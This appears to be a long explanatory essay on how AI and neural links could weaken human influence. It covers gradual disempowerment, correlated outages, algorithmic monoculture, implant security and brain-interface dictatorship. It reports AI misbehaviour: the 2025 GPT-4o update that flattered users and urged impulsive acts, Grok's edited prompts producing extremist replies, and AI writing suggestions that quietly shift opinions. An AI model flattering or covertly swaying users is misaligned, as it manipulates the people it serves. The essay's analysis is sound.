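Competition between providers protects users from a bad provider, but according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), it may not protect people's influence over society. The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because institutions can't function without human work and thought. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and wages about 60% of its income. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave even some autocracies a reason to build schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, this helped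 bring about democracy two generations later.

AI systems could remove the need for human participation. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Income would move from workers to the owners of AI systems, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms and individuals would also stop investing in human skills that they expected AI to replace, which would make people even less useful. Culture might change too, because ideas that harm people have so far spread only through people, and AI systems could spread such ideas among themselves.

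Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to protect themselves through the law, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money influencing the politicians and public opinion that might have stopped them. AI systems that obey their owners don't solve the problem, since an owner may want to replace workers. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems use the same resources more profitably.

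*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, observes that both combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is open to doubt because mass unemployment could bring down governments, or leave companies without customers, long before AI systems could run an economy alone. Either might halt the progress that the scenario depends on.

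Institutions also sometimes serve people they don't need. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. Norway's government has large oil revenues and so depends less on its citizens' taxes, yet it remains a democracy. Institutions can therefore stay responsive for reasons other than dependence on human labour, but these cases offer limited reassurance. Today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Several Gulf monarchies were not democracies when they found oil and have not become democracies since. Countries with strong institutions may therefore be able to keep them if they act before their citizens lose bargaining power.

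### Whether links would keep people needed

Supporters of neural links propose them as a solution to this problem. Bashkansky hopes for a future in which AI "directly empowers humans rather than replacing us". If people with links did better work than AI systems alone, employers and governments would still need them, and the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain.

That would probably help workers only briefly, because a faster link gives a one-time gain while AI systems keep improving. Once an AI system could do the whole job better alone, an employer would have no more use for a linked worker than for an unlinked one. Devices that improved human thinking itself might delay this longer, but none exist for healthy people.

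Links could also speed up people's loss of influence. Human judgement enters institutions through millions of decisions by customers, managers and voters. If an AI system drafted those decisions and people accepted them, a company could truthfully report that a person had approved everything, even though very little of the judgement was human. Brain recordings of skilled people at work might also help developers build the systems that replace them. This is speculation, but Conduit already trains its models on brain activity paired with what people were writing at the time.

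A more hopeful possibility is that people use links to express what they want in more detail and to object when an institution ignores it. That would work only if users controlled the AI system at the other end and institutions still had a reason to listen, and a link doesn't provide either condition.

Neural links would therefore probably slow the process slightly at first, for as long as people with links outperformed AI systems working alone. After that, they would be more likely to speed it up, because people would still depend on their links when institutions no longer depended on people. Both effects look small compared with that of AI itself. The scenario doesn't require implants, since companies can replace workers without them.

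## What happens when many people rely on one AI system

A system that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If a million people each have a separate system of that quality, about a thousand of them are without one at any moment, and the other 999,000 can help. If the million people share one system, the average user has the same amount of downtime, but everyone loses the system at once and nobody is left to cover for anyone else. This is a correlated failure, in which many people fail in the same way at the same time because they rely on the same thing.

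No neural link has enough users to fail on this scale, so the real cases come mostly from cloud computing, chatbots and heart implants.

### Outages

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which provides email, documents and video meetings to businesses and governments, stopped working for many of its customers. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, and affected 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026) lists police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers affected, and Euronews' *Microsoft outage explained* (2026) adds doctors' surgeries.

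Deutscher (2026) writes in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. That figure may be the service's whole user base rather than the number who lost access, because 365Fanatic notes that the severity varied by region and some people had partial access.

The cause was a software update that Microsoft had made in July. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that the company tested the update under heavy traffic only on older, weaker machines, which were less prone to the fault. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to three ordinary conditions that coincided in November: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the Teams meeting app had moved onto the servers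 that handle email, and usage in North America was at its peak.

A safety mechanism then spread the failure. When a server stops responding, the network sends its traffic to healthy ones, so

load on each working server = total traffic ÷ number of working servers

That day, 14% of the servers were out of use, so each of the others had to carry about 16% more load than normal. The extra load triggered the same fault in one server after another, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. With 80% out, each remaining server would have to carry five times its normal load. Servers that engineers restarted soon failed again under the waiting traffic. Microsoft had divided its servers into separate regional units, but another fault let the failure spread between them.

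Using several AI providers gives some protection, but they can fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a routing error blocked some people from ChatGPT for about half an hour, and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) counts more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reports that outages of a single service are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

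The outages may have coincided by chance. OpenAI and Anthropic each described a fault in their own systems, and Xinhua found no confirmed common cause. But SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, traced its outage to a computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were evidently using the same site. Customers who pay for a second AI service as a backup usually can't tell whether both services run in the same computing centre.

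Outages already affect devices people use with their bodies. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, caused problems for about fourteen and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected mattresses couldn't change the temperature or angle of their beds, because the controls relied on Amazon's data centres. Acts of war can also cause outages. In March 2026 drones struck several AWS data centres in the Middle East, Haranas reports.

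The effect of an outage on users of a neural link would depend on where the software ran. T15, the man with ALS whose speech decoder runs on computers in his home, could have kept talking during any of these outages. If his decoder had needed a model in a distant data centre, he and everyone else with the same implant would have been unable to speak through it for a day, even if they needed to call an ambulance.

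During an outage, Bradford Smith, who drafts replies with Grok, could go back to typing slowly with his implant. Healthy people who used a link at work could manage without the AI system only if they had kept up the skills it had taken over. A doctor who had lost the ability to spot growths could normally ask a colleague to look, but in an outage the colleague might also be without the AI system and have lost the same ability.

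### Updates that change everyone's AI

People notice an outage straight away. A faulty update can be harder to notice, because the system keeps working and may even seem better.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the flattery probably reached a very large number of people in under a week.

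The fault came from training, in which developers score a model's answers with several reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

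OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. Automated tests looked good, but none measured flattery. Most users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

Asking users whether they were happy couldn't have caught this fault, because the model was pleasing them too much. Comparing its answers to different users might not have caught it either. The model encouraged people in whatever they already felt, so its failures were correlated even though an angry person and an anxious person would have received quite different replies.

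A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining the model, by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies to every conversation. An edit can affect all users within minutes. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of the founders of xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction.

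On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers to unrelated questions on X. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI attributed this to an update that included instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Some of those posts were extremist, so some of Grok's replies were too. The update was live for 16 hours.

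People noticed these changes quickly because Grok's replies were public and some were absurd. They would have struggled to notice an instruction to be slightly more favorable about one company's products, particularly in private conversations. Users would find such an edit equally hard to detect whether it came from a careless engineer, an owner with an agenda or a government.

With a neural link, an update could change what users appear to say. It might, for instance, change k, the weight that a speech decoder gives to its language prior. In the earlier example, the signal favoured "hearse" over "horse" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the prior made "horse" 20 times as likely. The decoder chooses "horse" when 20ᵏ is more than 1.5, which means k is above about 0.14. An update that raised k from 0.1 to 0.2 would therefore change "hearse" to "horse" for every user whose signal was equally ambiguous.

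Such an update might well improve average accuracy, and most users would be pleased, but the undertaker would find that his implant had become worse overnight. An update to a closed-loop implant for depression could be even harder to judge, because the new setting would affect the mood in which users assessed it.

### Break-ins

Security researchers have shown that implants can be open to attack. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues used radio equipment in a laboratory to read private data from an implanted defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, and to change its settings. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues called the danger of an attack on a deep brain stimulator "brainjacking". They thought an attacker might be able to cause pain, impair movement or alter a patient's emotions and impulses, though they knew of no real case.

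Devices that only read the brain can leak information. In a 2012 study, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of banks, numbers and faces while a cheap EEG headset recorded their brain activity. The brain tends to respond more strongly to something familiar or meaningful. The recordings reduced the uncertainty about private facts, such as a volunteer's bank, by roughly 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. This is far from reading thoughts, and the volunteers had to look at pictures the researchers had chosen. But headsets don't require surgery, so millions of people could end up wearing them.

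In 2025, Tyler Schroder and colleagues at Yale University examined the risks to newer brain-computer interfaces and judged network attacks to be a bigger danger than physical tampering. They recommended encrypting data sent to and from the brain, checking carefully who is allowed to change the software, limiting connections to the internet and allowing updates without surgery.

American regulators already require some of this. Since 2023, companies applying to sell a medical device that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. But a plan is of little use after the company closes, as users of several abandoned implants have found.

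An attacker who takes over the system that sends out updates for a central network might reach every user at once, whereas an attacker who uses a radio must stand near the patient and can harm only one person at a time. If the implants could stimulate the brain, victims might just feel unusually anxious and not realise they had been hacked, unlike people with a hacked email account, who eventually see messages they didn't write.

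### One adviser for 101 people

The last kind of correlated failure can happen even when the system is running as its operator intended. Every adviser is sometimes wrong, and people who rely on the same one make the same mistakes.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how groups can be wiser than their members. Take 101 people who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are right:

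P = Σ C(101, n) × 0.6ⁿ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ⁿ, summed from n = 51 to n = 101

C(101, n) is the number of ways to choose n people from 101. The probability that a majority is right is about 98%. On average about 61 people are right, and the number usually stays within five or so of that, so it rarely drops as low as 50. Most of the mistakes cancel out because different people make different ones.

If all 101 people instead follow one adviser who is also right 60% of the time, each person is as accurate as before. But they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as one person voting alone.

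Most of the damage is done long before everybody follows the adviser. If just 20 people do and the other 81 still think for themselves, there are two cases:

- The adviser is right 60% of the time. The 20 followers then need only 31 of the others to be right, which is almost certain.
- The adviser is wrong 40% of the time. Now 51 of the other 81 have to be right, which happens about a third of the time.

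Overall, the majority is right about 73% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.33). With a fifth of the group giving up its own judgement, the group's error rate has risen from 2% to 27%.

Real people never judge with complete independence. They read the same newspapers and share the same prejudices, and if the evidence misleads nearly everyone in one case out of ten, adding more voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy much above 90%. The 98% figure is therefore a best case. But even partial independence makes the majority more accurate, and a shared adviser reduces that independence.

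### Monoculture

A single disease can wipe out a monoculture, which is a farm planted with only one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when no disaster occurs.

In one model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both. One firm hires its top choice, then the other hires its highest-ranked remaining applicant. If both use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own recruiters, it would often get its own first choice, and its recruiters' mistakes would differ from the first firm's.

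Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can hire worse people overall when they both use the same algorithm than when neither does, even if it is more accurate than either firm's recruiters and each firm does better by using it whatever the other does. Ana and Ben, the two workers who both got a neural link and ended up poorer, were in the same position. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, so the result is a warning about advisers that are only somewhat better than people.

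Monoculture can be worse for the applicants. If five firms each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about one in 3,000. If all five use the same screening system with that error rate, the chance is one in five. She may never learn why she can't find work, because each rejection makes the others seem justified.

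Using different AI systems may not solve the problem, because they can give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, examined how language models respond to open-ended requests, which have many good answers. In one test, the researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other comparing it to a weaver. Across a larger set of requests, answers from different companies' models had average similarity scores of 71% to 82%, on a scale where 100% means the same meaning.

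Many human poets have compared time to a river, and the models learned from human writing, but 1,250 people would surely have given some less common answers, such as a dentist's waiting room or a grandmother's kitchen. The models probably resemble one another because their developers use similar data and training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. So a person who switches provider to get a fresh opinion may get the same opinion in slightly different words.

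Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar effect on human writers in 2024. About 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more novel and better written, particularly when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more like one another. Each writer gained from the help, so none had a reason to refuse it, even though it made the whole collection less varied.

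The same thing could happen to people who use a link to think. A research team is useful partly because its members have different ideas, and ten linked researchers who start from the same suggestion might all explore the same idea. Developers could reduce this by having the system give each person a different suggestion. That would be easier in a central network, where one operator can see what everyone has already received, but the operator would have to be willing to accept some worse suggestions for the sake of variety.

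### Suggestions that change opinions

An AI system can also shift people's opinions without giving them advice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and in a survey afterwards, their own opinions had shifted the same way.

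Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed with two larger experiments, in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as standardised tests and the death penalty. People who received biased suggestions moved towards the AI system's position by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Most of them didn't notice the bias or its influence on them.

Warning participants that the assistant might be biased, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. The arguments in the suggestions didn't fully explain it. One possible reason for the shift is that people who accept a suggestion have, in a sense, written the argument themselves, and people tend to bring their opinions into line with what they have said.

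Half a point is a substantial change for a few minutes of writing, but the researchers measured it right after the task, and it may fade. People encounter bias from friends, newspapers and politicians too, but those biases differ and partly cancel out, like the mistakes of independent jurors. If most people wrote with one assistant, its bias would push them all the same way. In a country divided 52 to 48 on some question, an assistant could reverse the majority by changing the minds of three people in a hundred.

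People can switch off a writing assistant they dislike, but someone with a speech implant can't switch off the language prior without making far more errors. As long as the implant decodes sounds, the prior can do little to change the political opinions a user expresses, because phrases like "tax relief" and "tax burden" require different mouth movements. A future decoder that worked from a vague signal about meaning would have to choose between such phrases itself. If it usually chose the same one, many people would end up using that phrase, and these experiments suggest that some would come to agree with the view it implies.

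### How good a shared adviser would have to be

The natural objection is that AI systems are often much more than 60% accurate. If one adviser is right 90% of the time, it seems perverse to ask people to rely on their own worse judgement for the sake of variety.

A person deciding alone who is right 60% of the time does better by following any adviser that is right more often than that. But a group of 101 such people, judging independently and deciding by majority, is already right 98% of the time, so a shared adviser has to be right more than 98% of the time to improve the group's decisions. If the adviser is right between 60% and 98% of the time, each person has good reason to follow it, but the group becomes less accurate when they all do.

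The group could also treat the adviser as one voice among many. When errors are independent, the best weight for each opinion is proportional to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance that it is right. An adviser with p = 0.9 should therefore count for

log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 5.4 people

If the 101 people vote first and the adviser's opinion then counts as 5.4 extra votes, the group is right about 99% of the time, more often than the people or the adviser alone. People who see the advice before voting no longer vote independently. A neural link that offered an answer as soon as its user began to wonder about a question would give the advice before the user had formed an opinion.

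Many choices never go to a vote, however. When 101 people each choose a treatment for the same illness, what matters is how many choose well. About 61 do on their own, compared with an average of about 91 when they all follow the 90% adviser. But when the adviser is wrong, all 101 choose badly.

When many people rely on one AI system, they can all make the same mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm adds up. If 101 people watch the same dull film, the harm is no worse than 101 separate dull evenings. But 101 banks that make the same bad loan may all fail together, with none able to rescue the others. A shared adviser is a good choice when the harm from each mistake stays separate and people can recover from it. It is much riskier for elections, financial markets and the supervision of AI systems, where society relies on some people being right when others are wrong.

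### Where a central system is safer

A central operator can repair a known fault for everyone at once. By contrast, when the FDA announced in August 2017 that about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed a software update to close a security hole, each patient had to visit a clinic to get it. The update took about three minutes, and the pacemakers of patients who didn't go remained vulnerable. Based on earlier updates, the FDA estimated a 0.003% chance that a device would stop working completely, which would be about 14 failures if every patient had the update. No patient was known to have been attacked, so doctors and patients had to weigh the small risk of the update against the unknown risk of an attack.

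Central protection can also reduce the average number of victims. For example, if a million people with implants each looked after their own security and 1% of them were hacked each year, there would be 10,000 victims a year. If one expert company protected them all, with a 0.1% chance each year that someone broke into the whole system, the average would be 1,000 victims a year, but a break-in would affect all million people at once. People who care mainly about the average should prefer the central system, but those who think an attack on a million brains would be far worse than a million separate attacks might not.

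Fixes released quickly can cause new failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had to be repaired by hand. Security companies release such updates quickly because attackers move quickly, which leaves little time for testing.

AI may be making this trade-off harder. Deutscher reports that AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months, and that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the outages of November 2026 on companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. The known facts only weakly support Clayton's explanation. The update that caused the Microsoft outage was a fix for an earlier problem, but it dated from July and had not been rushed. A router fault grounded American flights the next day.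 Still, the general worry is reasonable, because people who must install more fixes have less time to check each one.

Operators can limit the danger by sending an update to a few users first. OpenAI's update reached everyone in two days, and a slower release might have spared most users the flattery if someone had been checking for it. Microsoft released its July update over several weeks, but this didn't help because the fault appeared only under unusual conditions that arose months later. By then every server had the faulty code, and Constantin reports that Microsoft's normal tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one so old. If Microsoft had left a fifth of its servers on the older version, those servers would not have had the fault, but they could not have carried all the traffic alone.

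## Could governments use brain interfaces to entrench dictatorship?

A government could run a central AI network too, and it has more power than a company to make people join. Jack Rafferty (2021), a charity director writing in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, argues that brain-computer interfaces could make dictatorship permanent, first in a few countries and eventually everywhere. His argument has five steps:

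1. Devices that read the brain would expose people who hide their opposition to the regime.
2. Devices that stimulate the brain could punish a disloyal thought as it formed. They might even prevent it, by suppressing anger at the state or producing affection for its leader.
3. A regime with both kinds of device would not fall to a revolt or a coup, and nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion.
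4. Free countries would still sometimes collapse into dictatorship, as they have in the past.
5. Countries could therefore lose their freedom but never regain it, so in the end none would be free.

### What Caplan had already argued

The economist Bryan Caplan had discussed some of these issues in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control nearly every part of life, didn't last longer. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China softened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less willing to make the sacrifices that total control required. Hardship didn't bring these regimes down, since both leaders had been secure in power while millions starved.

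In Caplan's account, better surveillance of the public would add little. The later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat came from officials who hid their doubts and rose through the party, and he suggested that brain scans might one day find them. He also thought that officials lost faith because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime could cut itself off from those countries, but it would then fall behind them and risk conquest. He therefore worried most about a world government, which would have no freer neighbours.

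Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admits that these are guesses.

Rafferty adds brain stimulation, which Caplan didn't discuss, and imagines devices in every citizen instead of scans for party members. He also thinks this could happen within a century. The biggest difference is that Rafferty's dictatorships don't need a world government. If a regime can stop its people from wanting what their neighbours have, it can survive beside free countries, and Caplan's estimate of 0.1% is much too low.

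### How permanent is permanent?

Rafferty gives no numbers for his last step, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose that in any century a free state has a 0.2 chance of falling and a dictatorship has a 0.3 chance of ending. The share of free states, F, settles where as many fall as recover:

0.2 × F = 0.3 × (1 − F)

This gives F = 0.3 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 60%. The table starts from that level and shows what happens if brain interfaces make dictatorships last longer.

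| Chance that a dictatorship ends, per century | Free states after 500 years | Free states in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 33% |
| 0.02 | 24% | 9% |
| 0.002 | 20% | 1% |
| 0 | 20% | None |

Rafferty's conclusion that every free country would fall for good is true only in the bottom row. With any chance of recovery, some states are free at any given time. But 9% is still a small share, and over the first 500 years a very durable dictatorship does almost as much damage as a permanent one. To answer him, a critic has to show that the chance of recovery would stay well above 0.02, not just above zero.

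The durability of free states matters just as much. If they also became ten times harder to topple, both chances would be 0.02 and half of all states would be free. The model also treats countries as independent, which they aren't. Caplan counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as essentially one event because the countries' falls were so closely tied.

The chance may never get very close to zero. Whoever operates the devices could use them to seize power, and a leader can die without an agreed heir. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A regime whose officials were physically unable to doubt the leader would presumably make more mistakes like that.

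### Decoding someone who resists

Rafferty's first step requires a device that can read the brain activity of people who don't want it read. The best-known attempt to decode language from outside the skull could not do this. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), they recorded the brain activity of three people as each listened to 16 hours of stories. They used the recordings to model how each person's brain responded to words. To decode a new recording, their software proposed sequences of words and kept the ones whose predicted brain response best matched the recording.

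UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) reports that the decoder's text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. When one participant heard a speaker say that he didn't have his driver's license yet, the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." The decoder could also help researchers identify which of five short stories a person was silently imagining.

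Participants who named animals in their heads or told themselves a different story easily prevented the decoder from recovering the story they were hearing. The decoder also did barely better than chance on people whose recordings were not in its training data, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The researchers therefore needed a person's cooperation both to train the decoder and to use it.

Training has since become much quicker. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, used ten hours of recordings from each of several reference participants. They recorded a new person for 70 minutes and trained software to convert that person's brain activity into the reference participants' patterns. On a measure of how closely the decoded text matched the original in meaning, the decoder scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance if the new person had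 watched silent films during the 70 minutes, and 9.2 if they had listened to stories. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3.

The decoder's output was still only approximate. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives the example of a woman who says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and doesn't want to stay there. The decoder's version began, "I was at a job I thought was boring." Airhart (2025) reports in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* that people could still make the results unusable by thinking about something else.

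But shorter training makes it easier to get people to cooperate without understanding what they are agreeing to. Someone who watches a cartoon in a scanner may not realise that the recording could help decode words from their brain. Tang and Huth give this as a reason for new rules on mental privacy.

A government could also get cooperation by threatening people. The participants in Texas were volunteers, so the experiments don't show how long a frightened prisoner could keep thinking about animals. If the output turned to nonsense whenever an interrogator mentioned the president, the interrogator might take that as a sign of guilt, so a prisoner who kept their thoughts private might still not be safe.

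An fMRI scanner fills a room, and the person inside has to lie still, so a government couldn't use one to monitor citizens as they go about their day. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used data from 723 people and found that words were easier to decode with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field, than with EEG caps, but MEG also usually requires a large machine in a shielded room. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a system using MEG got 29% of characters wrong when volunteers typed sentences they had memorised. Typing is an action, so decoding it is some way from reading a private thought.

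An EEG headset is portable, but it reveals much less. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person for about 49 hours and decoded the words they were silently reading better than chance. Results kept improving with more data, and a government could collect far more than one researcher. But Jain also points out that training a decoder directly on spontaneous thoughts would require knowing what the person was really thinking at each moment, and there is no way to check that, even with longer recordings.

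### Inner speech and a mental password

Implants give a clearer signal. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. When the participants imagined saying a word, the electrodes picked up a weaker version of the activity pattern produced by trying to say it aloud.

Three of them then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned the sentences into text. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16, a woman with paralysis from a stroke. With 125,000 words, error rates ranged from 26% to 54% in the two participants who tried it.

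The researchers had told the participants what to imagine, so they also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. T12 memorised a row of three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited, activity in a speech area revealed the directions, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". It didn't reveal them when she had to remember only one arrow, or a shape made of lines. In another task, T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted.

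More open-ended thinking was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues expect that decoding may work only for thoughts that people put into words, such as counting or remembering song lyrics.

This supports part of Rafferty's first step, because an implant can pick up words its user never meant to share. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech. But a transcript would not be enough to identify a dissident, because someone who silently says "down with the president" may be remembering a poster or worrying about what the implant will pick up.

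Electrodes in other regions might reveal more about decisions. Scientific American describes a volunteer who played blackjack while researchers recorded from the parietal cortex. Some neurons tracked the total of the volunteer's hand, and others became active when the volunteer decided whether to take another card. That is a narrow choice in a game with known rules, and nobody has found a comparable signal for political loyalty.

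Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to keep inner speech private. In one, they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on recordings, but they had not yet tried it in live use. In the other, participant T12 had to think of a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", before the decoder would start. The system correctly detected the password or its absence 98.75% of the time.

These methods protect users from accidental leaks but not from whoever controls the software. A government that issued the implants could remove the password or train the decoder to pick up inner speech instead of ignoring it.

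### Screening the people at the top

Caplan's version of the danger would need much less technology than Rafferty's. Suppose a regime is choosing its next leader from 200 senior officials, and 20 of them secretly want reform. A brain scan correctly flags 90% of the reformers and wrongly flags 10% of the loyalists, or 18 people from each group. The regime passes over all 36 and chooses from the other 164, only two of whom are reformers. The chance of choosing a reformer falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

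If the regime changes leader three times a century and ends whenever a reformer takes over, the scans cut its chance of ending within a century from 27% to about 4%. In the earlier model, that would reduce the long-run share of free states from 58% to 15%.

The same scan would work badly on the public. In a population of one million that included 10,000 dissidents, it would detect 9,000 of them and wrongly flag 99,000 other people. A brutal regime might accept those errors, but punishing eleven loyal people for every dissident caught would create new enemies.

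No known test of political loyalty comes close to 90% accuracy. People's views can also change after they take power, when nobody can order them into a scanner. Even so, loyalty screening seems a more realistic danger than Rafferty's, because it requires a few hundred scans instead of a billion implants.

*The Times* of London reported in July 2022 that researchers at an institute in Hefei, China, had announced a system that used brain waves and facial expressions to judge how Communist Party members responded to political education. The institute deleted the announcement after people criticised it online.

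### Headsets at work and in the army

Some employers already monitor workers' brains. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese factories, state-owned companies and the military were using caps with EEG sensors to look for tiredness, anxiety and anger. One electrical equipment maker in Hangzhou used the readings to adjust the pace of work and the length of breaks. A power company in the same province credited its monitoring programme with about 2 billion yuan in extra profit since 2014. The claim is hard to believe without a comparison between monitored and unmonitored workers.

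Monitoring fatigue is more plausible, since EEG can show overall states such as alertness and tiredness. The Australian company SmartCap sells a headband that mines and trucking firms use to warn drivers who may be about to fall asleep. So far, the US Air Force is only studying Neurable's headphones. Employers and officers cannot use either device to find out what the wearer thinks of them.

But even an inaccurate device can be dangerous. In 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic. Part of the evidence was an EEG test that supposedly showed she remembered committing the crime, although the method had little scientific support. A dictatorship could use an equally poor test to justify arresting people it already suspected, or to frighten people who believed it worked.

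Public opposition can stop some of these projects even in an authoritarian country. In 2019 a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, put headbands on pupils to measure their attention. Local officials suspended their use after photographs and videos caused an outcry.

### What stimulation could compel

Rafferty writes that governments with implants in every citizen would "need only turn up the dial" to keep them loyal. Part of his evidence is a 1963 experiment in which the Spanish neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to an electrode in its brain. Delgado believed he had reduced the bull's aggression. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein later argued that the current had only forced the animal to turn aside.

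Pleasure might be a more powerful tool. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and a colleague described a man who could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button, and did so up to 1,500 times in three hours. This suggests that some people would do a lot to keep receiving the stimulation. Heath was trying to make the man, who was gay, attracted to women, and claimed some success. But the claim rests on one patient under heavy pressure from his doctors, so it is poor evidence that stimulation can change what people want.

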